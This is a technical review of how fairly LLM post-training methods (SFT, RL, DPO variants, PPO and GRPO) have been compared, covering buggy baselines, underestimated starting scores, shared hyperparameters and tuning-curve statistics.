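The next table uses the six mathematics tests from the LUFFY paper and three tests on other subjects. The two corrected methods have three training runs each, and the re-runs of LUFFY and ReLIFT have one. The other scores come from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
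| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

In mathematics, the two-stage method went from 1.9 points behind LUFFY to 6.9 points ahead of LUFFY's published score. It beat SRFT, the best mixed method, by 3.8 points. SFT alone, without any reinforcement learning, outscored LUFFY.

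LUFFY's 13-point lead on other subjects also disappeared, which removes most of the evidence that SFT makes the final model rigid. The corrected SFT model was still fairly weak on these tests, but reinforcement learning raised its score by 7.5 points. SRFT scored highest on them, 2.6 points above the two-stage method, so the reversal is complete only in mathematics.

The two-stage method may still have had an advantage in compute, because it ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT. Limozin and colleagues also tested a version with only 50 steps and a higher learning rate. It scored 55.6 in mathematics and used $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Counted the same way, the full version would need about $14 \times 10^{19}$, twice as much as LUFFY. The short version is the fairer comparison, and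 it still scores higher than both LUFFY and ReLIFT.

### A larger gap on Llama

Limozin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model with much less mathematics in its training. Across five mathematics tests, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7 and SFT alone scored 33.9. The best mixed method, HPT, scored 21.5, and LUFFY scored 14.4.

This is probably because Llama could initially solve few of the problems. After SFT, it earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of correct attempts to learn from. With LUFFY or ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Both methods were supposed to help when a model's own attempts fail, but a separate SFT stage helped far more.

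The prompts also differed. Earlier papers had used a simplified prompt for Llama because the model could not follow the full one. Llama could follow the full prompt after correct SFT, so Limozin and colleagues used it in their own runs, including those of LUFFY and ReLIFT. This change may have lowered those two methods' scores. But HPT, Prefix-RFT and SRFT, whose published scores came from the simplified prompt, also scored no more than 21.5, so the prompt is unlikely to explain most of the 22.2-point gap.

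### A learning rate ten times lower

SRFT's comparison with SFT had a different weakness, a low learning rate for the SFT model. SRFT's developers set it to 0.000005, a tenth of the rate in the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this SFT run in verl, without the DeepSpeed bug, it scored 48.3 on the six tests from the table of repairs. With the settings from the LUFFY paper, SFT scored 53.8.

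The faulty OpenRLHF run also scored 48.3. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a bad setting can lower a score as much as a serious bug. The learning rate probably caused most of the 5.5-point gap, but the weaker run also used twice the batch size and a different schedule, so the gap can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

SRFT averages 55.9 on these tests. Its developers reported 49.7 for SFT, which gave their method a lead of 6.2 points. The lead over the better SFT run is 2.1 points, and that SFT model has not yet had any reinforcement learning.

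### How fair was the correction?

Limozin and colleagues took their SFT settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers rather than running a long search, so repairing the code was enough to raise the SFT score. Their reinforcement-learning stage is harder to judge because it used several recent improvements to GRPO, such as a higher upper limit for clipping, that may have given it an advantage over some of the older methods.

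Their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the published result in mathematics. One run is not enough to tell whether the gap came from chance, the new implementation or something in the original evaluation. Using the published score avoids the problem and doesn't change the ranking in mathematics.

Limozin and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and that they could not confirm how the developers of ReLIFT and HPT had run SFT. They add that a mixed method might still improve on a properly trained SFT model if it started from one. None of the papers had tried this, because the methods were meant to replace the two stages. Most of the published evidence that mixing is better therefore no longer holds, but mixing could still be useful.

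The developers of the five methods do not appear to have replied publicly, and the older results still circulate. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), which proposes another way to combine SFT with reinforcement learning, came out a month after the correction and does not cite it, though the paper may have been finished before the correction came out. The paper repeats the claim that SFT followed by reinforcement learning may not consistently beat reinforcement learning alone. One of the three papers it cites for this introduced CHORD, another mixed method, whose SFT results Limozin and colleagues say may need checking.

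### Starting models that scored too low

A comparison baseline can be faulty even if training was done correctly. Many papers on reinforcement learning report how much a model improved over its own score before training. Measuring that starting score requires choosing a prompt, a sampling temperature, a maximum response length and a program to extract the final answer from the response.

Suppose a model solves 64% of a set of problems but writes the answer in the expected format only 77% of the time. If the grading program fails to recognize answers in any other format, the measured score is 49%. Training that taught the model only the format would raise its score by 15 points and look like a large improvement in reasoning.

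*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) checked the scores that seven widely shared papers gave for their models before RL training against scores from the models' developers or from a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers gave starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the starting model, when measured properly, did better than the trained model.

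Their best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems, even when its rewards were random. The paper put the model's starting score at about 49%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) measured 64.3%. Prabhu worked on both critiques, so they are not fully independent, but two other groups also reported about 64%. The table shows how much of each gain remains if the scores after training are correct and only the starting score changes.

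| What earned a reward | Reported gain (points) | Gain from 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The expected format | 16.4 | about 1 |

Rewarding the format alone brought the model to about 65%, almost exactly the score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured without training. We would expect this if the original evaluation had mainly missed answers in the wrong format. Random rewards seemed to provide three-quarters of the benefit of correct ones when measured from the original starting score, but they provide a little under half when measured from the higher one. The difference between correct and random rewards is 7.4 points in both columns because it doesn't depend on the starting score.

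In the second case, a smaller Qwen model trained on a single example improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, as Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* reports in summarizing the critique. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same starting model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Much of the improvement remains, but its size is uncertain because the starting score varied by 5.5 points between evaluations.

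According to the same summary, a third gain, on a set of school mathematics problems, came from training a model to be more confident in its own answers. But when the starting model used the standard answer format, it scored higher than the trained model.

### Would better evaluation also raise the trained scores?

These calculations change only one side of the comparison. If a better evaluation added 15 points to every model, before and after training, the original gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues accept that it would be better to test all the models in one setup, but say that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

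Scores on both sides of the comparison are not very likely to rise equally. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that the checker can parse, so a trained model should already use the right format and have less to gain. Still, the critique shows only that the reported gains are unreliable, which doesn't mean the methods have no effect.

Later experiments suggest that the strange results were partly real but depended on the model and the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested several algorithms on a choice between two actions with the same average reward. REINFORCE correctly showed no preference, but GRPO moved towards whichever action the model had preferred at the start. If a model's favourite answer is usually correct, this bias could raise its score even when the rewards carry no information.

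In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared different models and tasks. They found that training on one example or with inaccurate rewards worked only where the model was already strong, meaning it often found a correct answer given several attempts. On harder tasks, these techniques taught the model little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

### Testing published models again

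Hochlehnert and colleagues could test both sides of the comparison because they chose models that anyone can download. They first showed how much scores can vary for the same model. On AIME 2024, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Results differed between random seeds and even between computing clusters. One model scored 22.2 with one evaluation program and 17.7 with another with the same settings.

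They then tested many models with the same program, using ten seeds for the small tests and prompts suited to each model. The table shows some of their results, with each starting model followed by versions that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
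| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in any of the three Open-RS models. They confirmed a gain for DeepScaleR, which started from the same R1-Distill model and improved by about eight points on both AIME tests. R1-Distill had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may be why most attempts to improve it further achieved little.

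Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not already been trained with it. Oat-Zero scored 15.1 points higher on MATH-500 than its properly measured starting model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 19.3 points higher. Underestimating the starting models' scores had therefore exaggerated the benefit of reinforcement learning for these models, but the benefit was real.

Oat-Zero and LIMR improved by 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but hardly changed on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero, however, improved about equally on both tests.

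They also conclude that SFT gives larger and more general gains than reinforcement learning. SFT raised one model, OpenThinker, from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME 2025. But OpenThinker learned from solutions written by a larger model, while the models in the table had mostly learned from their own attempts. Their evaluation treated the finished models alike but could not correct for differences in training data, which may explain much of SFT's advantage.

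## Does running every method in one codebase with the same settings settle it?

Evaluating finished models with the same program doesn't remove differences in how each group trained them. Li tried to remove those differences too, by writing 51 training algorithms into a single framework called OXRL. The algorithms share the code for loading models, reading data and updating weights, and differ only in how they calculate the loss. Li made about 240 training runs with Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The project took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li prices at roughly $705.

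Li reports scores for 24 of the 51 algorithms, and PPO is not one of them. All the models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. SFT used the dataset's worked solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. Almost everything else was the same for every method, including a learning rate of 0.000001 and batches of eight problems. DPO and three of the best-known related methods also used the same β of 0.1.

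### Twenty versions of DPO

At 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants with five seeds each. Nineteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026. No variant beat plain DPO by that standard. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO 53.9% (p = 0.013) and a variant called DPOP 53.6% (p = 0.019). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse, at 38.2%.

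With so few runs, the test could miss quite large gains. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A variant with the same spread would need a true lead of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. The result rules out a very large improvement from most of these losses at these settings, but it can't distinguish a variant that is four points better from one that is no better.

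The bug that gave DPO identical scores under three seeds also affected SFT and the other offline methods. It came from a default in PyTorch, which falls back on seed 0. Each run started from an existing model, so the runs didn't differ in their initial weights either. As a result, one lucky run looked perfectly repeatable. SimPO had scored 43.4% under every seed, but when Li fixed the code and retrained SimPO three times, all three runs scored lower, with an average of 38.7%.

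The bug may also have affected the 20-variant experiment. Li notes that for 12 of the variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, as they would if the seeds had no effect. Yet every variant's test score varied between seeds, which should not happen when identical models always choose their most likely next token. Li does not explain the mismatch, so it is unclear what some of the standard deviations in the significance tests measure.

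### SimPO's rise from last to first

Li's most surprising result is that the ranking reversed as the models grew. The table below includes IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The strict scores count an answer only if it is in the expected format, while the lenient scores use a looser rule for finding the answer.

| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
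|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the strict rule, SimPO went from 15.7 points behind SFT to 9.4 points ahead. Under the lenient rule, it is fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, 4 points behind DPO and barely ahead of SFT. SimPO caught up with SFT under both rules, but it came first under the strict rule only because its answers were in the right format more often. Li also attributes much of the reversal to format.

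Li repeated the training with working seeds only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the scores at 7 billion come from one independent run per method. DPO's two runs at 3 billion differed by 4 points, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO in the strict scores at 7 billion could easily be chance.

Li also changed the training method between sizes. The smaller models were fully trained, but for the 7-billion-parameter model Li trained only LoRA's small added matrices, because full training did not fit on the hardware. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference. But for SFT and SimPO, the LoRA scores equal the original full-training scores to two decimal places, 18.04% and 6.90%. Two ways of training would rarely agree that closely, so a mistake in the runs or the table is possible.

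The 3-billion-parameter model is poorly suited to this check. Before training, it scored 10.7% by the strict rule and 62.9% by the lenient one. The models trained with SFT, DPO and SimPO all scored between 40% and 45% by the lenient rule, about 20 points below the starting model. Ranking by strict score at this size mostly measures how often each model used the right format.

A low learning rate may be a simpler explanation than model size for SFT's gain of only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. Li used the same rate for LoRA as for full training, and plain LoRA can learn too little at a low rate. But DPO and SimPO still improved by 8 and 10 points at that rate, so it would have to be especially unsuitable for SFT. Alternatively, a model that already solved three-quarters of the GSM8K problems may have had little to learn from the dataset's worked solutions.

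### Why the differences shrank on other tests

Li then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on harder competition problems and on general reasoning. On GSM8K, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart. The gap was only 0.54 points on the competition problems, and 0.47 points among six methods on the average of three general tests. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

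A gap of 0.54 points is smaller than the standard error of a single score on that test, which is about 0.6 points with 5,000 problems. SimPO's move from last place on GSM8K to second place on the harder problems is therefore probably noise. On the general tests, no trained model's average differed from the untrained model's by more than 0.3 points. Training on school mathematics had hardly changed the models' general reasoning, so there was little room for the algorithms to differ. Their similar scores don't show that they would perform equally well if each were trained on those tasks.

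### The same β is not the same setting

Li used one β for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, but β does different work in different losses. DPO compares the log-probabilities of whole responses. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token, which for a response of 100 tokens is a number 100 times smaller. If $\Delta$ is the difference between these averages for the preferred and rejected responses, SimPO's loss is

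$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$$

In SimPO, γ is the margin by which the preferred response should beat the rejected one. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the ratio γ/β was 5. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SimPO's developers recommend a ratio of 0.5, and its own search on one model also arrived at 0.5. At that ratio, a pair meets the margin when the preferred response's tokens are on average 1.6 times as probable as the rejected one's, compared with 148 times at Li's ratio.

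This changes which pairs the model learns from. The size of the update on each pair is proportional to a weight, $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the weight is 0.88 for a pair the model ranks incorrectly ($\Delta = -0.5$) and 0.05 for one it has already learned well ($\Delta = 2$). With Li's values, the weights are 0.63 and 0.57. Training therefore keeps updating the model substantially on pairs it has already learned well, and SimPO has no reference model to limit these updates.

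Li says that the 20 variants ran at their published defaults, but lists these values for SimPO. SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against the method. The settings alone can't explain that result, because SimPO did well at 7 billion parameters with the same values, although LoRA may have limited how far the larger model could drift.

The shared learning rate was less of a problem. Gorbatovski and colleagues got SimPO's best results at rates between 0.0000003 and 0.0000007, a little below Li's.

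### A score of nearly zero

Sharing code also doesn't guarantee that each algorithm's own part of it works. Li tested three versions of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO, which computes the probability ratio for each token, scored 58.0%, the best of all methods. CISPO, which Li describes as working on whole responses but clipping each token's ratio, scored 5.2%, below the untrained model's 31.2%. At 0.5 billion parameters, CISPO solved two of 1,319 problems (0.15%).

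CISPO destroyed an ability the model already had, whereas a weak algorithm would normally leave a model about where it started. Li also reports that clipping affected 73–85% of CISPO's updates and that its KL divergence came out as "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. These are signs of a bug or a badly unsuitable setting. Li calls the failure pathological, but also cites it as evidence that the level at which a method assigns credit matters a great deal. A run that produces invalid numbers can't support that conclusion. The remaining evidence is the 39.6% scored by GSPO, a third version, at a checkpoint after one pass over the data.

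SGRPO may itself have had room to improve, since it sampled four responses per problem and GRPO had done better with eight in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. But SGRPO also used more compute than DPO despite the equal settings, taking 2.8 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.33. Li did not run any online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether SGRPO would have kept its lead over DPO on the larger models.

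### What changed when each method had its own settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran their methods in one setup, but they tuned each method separately. They compared DPO with seven related methods, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each. The table shows the best settings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the number of combinations in the main search, and the score on Arena-Hard. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss raises one score and lowers the other separately.

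| Method | Loss | Combinations | Best β | Best learning rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 0.000001 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 0.0000006 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 15.1 |
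| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 0.0000007 | 13.5 |

The best β for SimPO was more than 3,000 times the best β for NCA. A shared value of 0.1 would have been right only for ASFT, the method that came last. The wrong value can also greatly reduce a method's win rate. On Reddit summaries, ASFT's win rate was 87.2% with the best β but 43.8% with β at 1. A comparison that fixed β at 1 would have made ASFT look very weak on a task where all eight methods scored between 87% and 93% when tuned.

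After tuning, the four pairwise methods were within 2.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard, and their error margins of almost 2 points overlap. Each of them beat all four pointwise methods. If the pairwise and pointwise labels were assigned at random, the pairwise methods would take the top four places one time in 70. The same split appeared on a Mistral model, but not clearly on a smaller Llama model or on the summaries.

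Uneven tuning is unlikely to have created the pairwise lead, because the pointwise methods had at least as many trials. SimPO had the fewest and still scored highest. On AlpacaEval, each pairwise method's three best runs also averaged higher than those of every pointwise method, so the lead does not depend on one lucky run per method. Some doubt remains because three of the pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, and might have improved at a lower one.

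Gorbatovski and colleagues had to change ORPO to fit it into the common setup. The original method combined SFT and preference training in one stage, without a β. In a preliminary experiment, that version scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval, while DPO scored 23.4. When they ran SFT as a separate stage first, ORPO scored 24.1. Someone who regards the single stage as the point of ORPO would say DPO won easily and the method in the table is a new one.

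With all this tuning, the experiments took 651 GPU-days, about 66 times as much GPU time as Li's whole study, though on an older type of GPU.

### Comparisons that include PPO

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* compared PPO with GRPO and REINFORCE on models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It used the same prompt, reward and training data for all three and reported that REINFORCE did best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, however, it calculated the methods' average scores in two ways. For PPO, it took the mean of all seven tests. For GRPO and REINFORCE, it averaged the three easier tests and the four harder ones separately, then took the mean of those two averages, which gives the easier tests more weight.

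| Method | Reported average, 7 billion | Mean of seven tests, 7 billion | Mean of seven tests, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 42.5 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 42.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 42.2 | 29.7 |

REINFORCE's lead over PPO on the larger model falls from 1.5 points to 0.3 when the results are calculated the same way for each method. REINFORCE still had a practical advantage on that model because it searched about 1.4 times per question, while PPO searched about twice. On the smaller model, REINFORCE's 3-point lead remains.

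That lead is hard to interpret because PPO sampled one response per question and the other methods sampled five. If the batch size of 512 counts questions, REINFORCE and GRPO learned from five times as many responses as PPO. The settings for PPO and GRPO came from one earlier project and those for REINFORCE from another. The study attributes REINFORCE's success to its lack of a reward baseline, but according to the appendix, REINFORCE used the five responses to estimate one.

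Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle and tested it on other tasks. On GSM8K, PPO scored 50.3%, GRPO 50.8% and DAPO 53.3%. Lian reports no repeated runs, and the limited number of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so PPO and GRPO are effectively tied. DAPO did best on three of the four tests and tied with GRPO on the fourth, but only with dynamic sampling, one of its main additions to GRPO, turned off. With it on, accuracy during training was lower and each step took over 25% longer.

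Lian's experiments with GRPO also show that copying settings from another paper can hurt results. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter model. On Lian's smaller model, that value gave clearly lower accuracy than 0.0075 or 0.01.

Before training, the same model scored 48.4% on GSM8K in Lian's evaluation and 31.2% in Li's. Both used the same evaluation software, but presumably with different prompts or answer rules. After DPO, Li's model scored 49.1%, which is 17.9 points above Li's starting score but only 0.7 points above Lian's. Some of the difference between the methods in Li's study at this model size may therefore come from how quickly they taught the model to answer in Li's chosen format.

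Spangher and colleagues made the largest comparison, with 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 runs. They used the same size of search for every algorithm and consulted the methods' developers about which values to include. The top group included DPO, IPO, GRPO, a method that imitates the best of several responses, and REINFORCE with a reward baseline.

But an equal search can suit some methods better than others. On dialogue, 12 of the 15 algorithms whose best settings they list did best at the lowest learning rate tested, 0.0000001. Those 12 might have improved at a lower rate, and there is no reason to expect them all to improve equally. They tested only models with 2 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a reversal on larger ones.

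### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly about plain DPO. Li found no variant that significantly beat it, Gorbatovski and colleagues found only small differences among tuned pairwise methods, and Spangher and colleagues put DPO in their top group, although their version trained on fresh samples. These studies used different models, tasks and amounts of tuning, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all three results. A new version of the DPO loss probably improves on tuned DPO by a few points at most.

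The three studies agree less about PPO. Spangher and colleagues found it about 10 points behind the best simple methods, but it was roughly level with GRPO in Lian's study and with both methods it was compared with on the larger search model. None of them reports a search over λ, the setting that had made PPO work on long reasoning. GRPO was among the best methods in Spangher and colleagues' study but often collapsed when training models to search.

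The sharpest disagreement is over SimPO. Li found it significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it had the highest Arena-Hard score of eight methods. The models and tasks differed, so the settings may not explain all of the disagreement. But Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 1.0 worked better than 0.1.

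## How can tuning effort be made equal?

Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of tuning trials, but they did not tune λ, which may matter more to PPO than anything they did tune. Researchers could also equalize effort by giving each method the same compute or working time, running each at its recommended settings, or tuning each until it stops improving, though the choice of rule changes what the comparison measures.

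| What is equal | Question it answers | Method it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Which does better after a given number of attempts? | One with few settings, or with expensive runs |
| Compute | Which does better on a given hardware budget? | One with cheap runs |
| Researcher time | Which should this team use? | One the team already knows |
| Use of recommended settings | Which works without tuning? | One whose settings come from similar tasks |
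| Tuning until scores level off | Which can produce the best model? | One with many settings or expensive runs |

Equalizing compute instead of the number of trials can change a comparison a lot. In the *Tülu 3* project, one PPO run used as much machine time as 14 DPO runs, so the compute for five PPO runs would be enough for 70 DPO runs. If both methods' scores followed the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the best of the 70 DPO scores would be about 2.4 points higher on average than the best of the five PPO scores. That advantage matters to a team deciding how to use its machines, but it isn't evidence that DPO can produce a better model.

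Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that giving two methods the same number of tuning trials can still be unfair. The methods have different settings to search, and earlier users of a popular method have already narrowed its ranges to good values through work that nobody can measure.

Tuning until scores level off comes closest to measuring $S^*$, the best average score an algorithm can reach. But scores can level off once the search has found the best values within its ranges, even if better ones lie outside them. For example, if a long search varies PPO's learning rate but keeps λ fixed at 0.95, scores on long reasoning could level off far below what PPO can reach.

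An unequal comparison can still be informative if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, since more tuning would only have helped it. In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, SimPO had the top score despite having the fewest trials. When the method with the larger budget wins, as length-normalized DPO did against PPO in *Tülu 3*, the budget may be the reason.

### The best score at each budget

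Dodge and colleagues plot the best score a researcher can expect against the number of trials, instead of choosing one budget. Suppose five random settings of method A score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54, and five of method B score 30, 40, 50, 56 and 60. With one trial, the expected score is the mean, 52.0 for A and 47.2 for B. With two trials, there are ten possible pairs of B's scores. The better score is 60 in four pairs, 56 in three, 50 in two and 40 in one, which averages 54.8. The same calculation for A gives 53.0.

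| Trials | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

A is better for a team that can run only one trial, and B is better with two or more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 54 and 60, would not show that B is risky for a team that can run it only once.

The curve needs no new training runs. After a random search with $N$ trials, sort the scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$. The expected best of $n$ trials is

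$$\sum_{j=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, v_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ scores in which $v_{(j)}$ is the highest. This version comes from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The original formula can count the same trial twice, which gives 52.8 and 53.3 for two trials in the example. Tang and colleagues proved that its estimates are too low on average. In their simulations based on two real text classifiers, using it sometimes led to the wrong conclusion about which classifier was better.

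Both formulas assume that the researcher drew the settings at random. If they chose each setting after seeing the previous result, the trials are not interchangeable and the curve describes the search only roughly.

In one example, Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical method, logistic regression, with a neural network at classifying the sentiment of sentences, running 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score up to about ten trials, and the network did better after that. A logistic regression run took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a network run took 39 seconds on a GPU. Logistic regression would therefore probably have stayed ahead for longer if they had counted time instead of trials.

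Dodge and colleagues also used the curve in reverse, to estimate how much tuning went into published scores. One paper had compared a new model with three others at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random search took about two trials to match the published score of the simplest baseline, but about 20 to match that of the new model. With more trials, all four models beat their published scores substantially, and which one scored highest depended on the number of trials. These estimates depend on the ranges Dodge and colleagues searched, because the original paper had not reported its own.

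### How many trials the curve needs

A tuning curve from a small search can be badly wrong. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of text classifiers. The more complex classifier eventually overtook the simpler one in only one of the samples.

The best of $n$ trials falls below a given score only if all $n$ do, so if $F$ is the chance that one trial falls below it, the chance for the best of $n$ is $F^n$. If 90% of settings score below 50, the best of 20 trials has a 12% chance of scoring below 50, but if 95% do, the chance is 36%. A search of 25 trials is too small to reliably distinguish 90% from 95%.

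Lourie and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence band for $F$ and convert it into a band around the whole curve. They suggest treating the evidence as strong where two methods' bands don't overlap, and as weak where only one band excludes the other method's estimated curve. In their comparison of two versions of the language model DeBERTa, 48 trials of each were enough to distinguish them at every budget.

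They multiply the number of trials by the average compute per trial when some runs use more compute than others. This adjustment can show that a setting isn't worth tuning. For the newer version of DeBERTa, they compared tuning the length of training with leaving it at the default of three passes over the data. After accounting for compute, they found weak evidence that the default was better.

### A published search over PPO and GRPO

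Few RLHF papers give enough results to draw such a curve. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) does, because it includes the settings and score of every run in its searches over PPO and GRPO. The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests safely and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Each run's score is its largest gain in reward over the starting model within a fixed range of KL divergence. Each method had 13 runs on safety and 15 on summaries. Applying the formula above to the published scores gives these expected best results.

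| Trials | Safety: GRPO | Safety: PPO | Summaries: GRPO | Summaries: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.247 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 1.81 | 0.264 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 0.276 | 0.195 |
| All | 2.12 | 2.08 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

On safety, GRPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 0.40 with one trial to 0.03 with all 13, when the best run of each is compared. Two GRPO runs with the same listed settings scored 2.10 and 1.91, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to show that either algorithm is better. GRPO was still much easier to tune on safety, since its worst run scored 1.89 and PPO's worst scored 0.92. On summaries, more trials helped PPO less, and its best run scored lower than 13 of the 15 GRPO runs.

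The methods had the same number of trials, but their searches were unequal in other ways. On safety, every PPO run used a batch size of 32 and every GRPO run used 256. The listed settings don't include λ. The runs also don't look like random draws, because the values are irregular and some combinations repeat. These results therefore support the claim that GRPO is easier to tune within the ranges searched, but they are weaker evidence about which method performs better when each is tuned as well as possible.

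Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the highest reward gain any method could achieve in the same KL range. It was 2.76 on safety and 0.387 on summaries, well above what either method achieved. They suggest that current reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation. Some of PPO's shortfall could instead come from the settings they left out of the search.

### Letting each side choose its search

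A researcher who knows one method better will probably choose better search ranges for it. The AlgoPerf benchmark for optimizers leaves this choice to the people who enter each method. It measures how quickly each method trains models to a target score on fixed hardware, across tasks such as translation and speech recognition.

Under external tuning, one of AlgoPerf's two tuning rules, entrants supply one set of search ranges for all the tasks. The organisers sample settings from those ranges and count only the best trial on each task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, describes this as a simulation of tuning with limited parallel resources. The organisers repeat the procedure five times and use the median time.

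Under self-tuning, an entry gets no extra trials, and the same procedure has to work on every task. It may spend time adjusting its own settings during training, but *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, counts that time as part of the result. Self-tuning entries originally had three times the usual time limit and now have 1.5 times.

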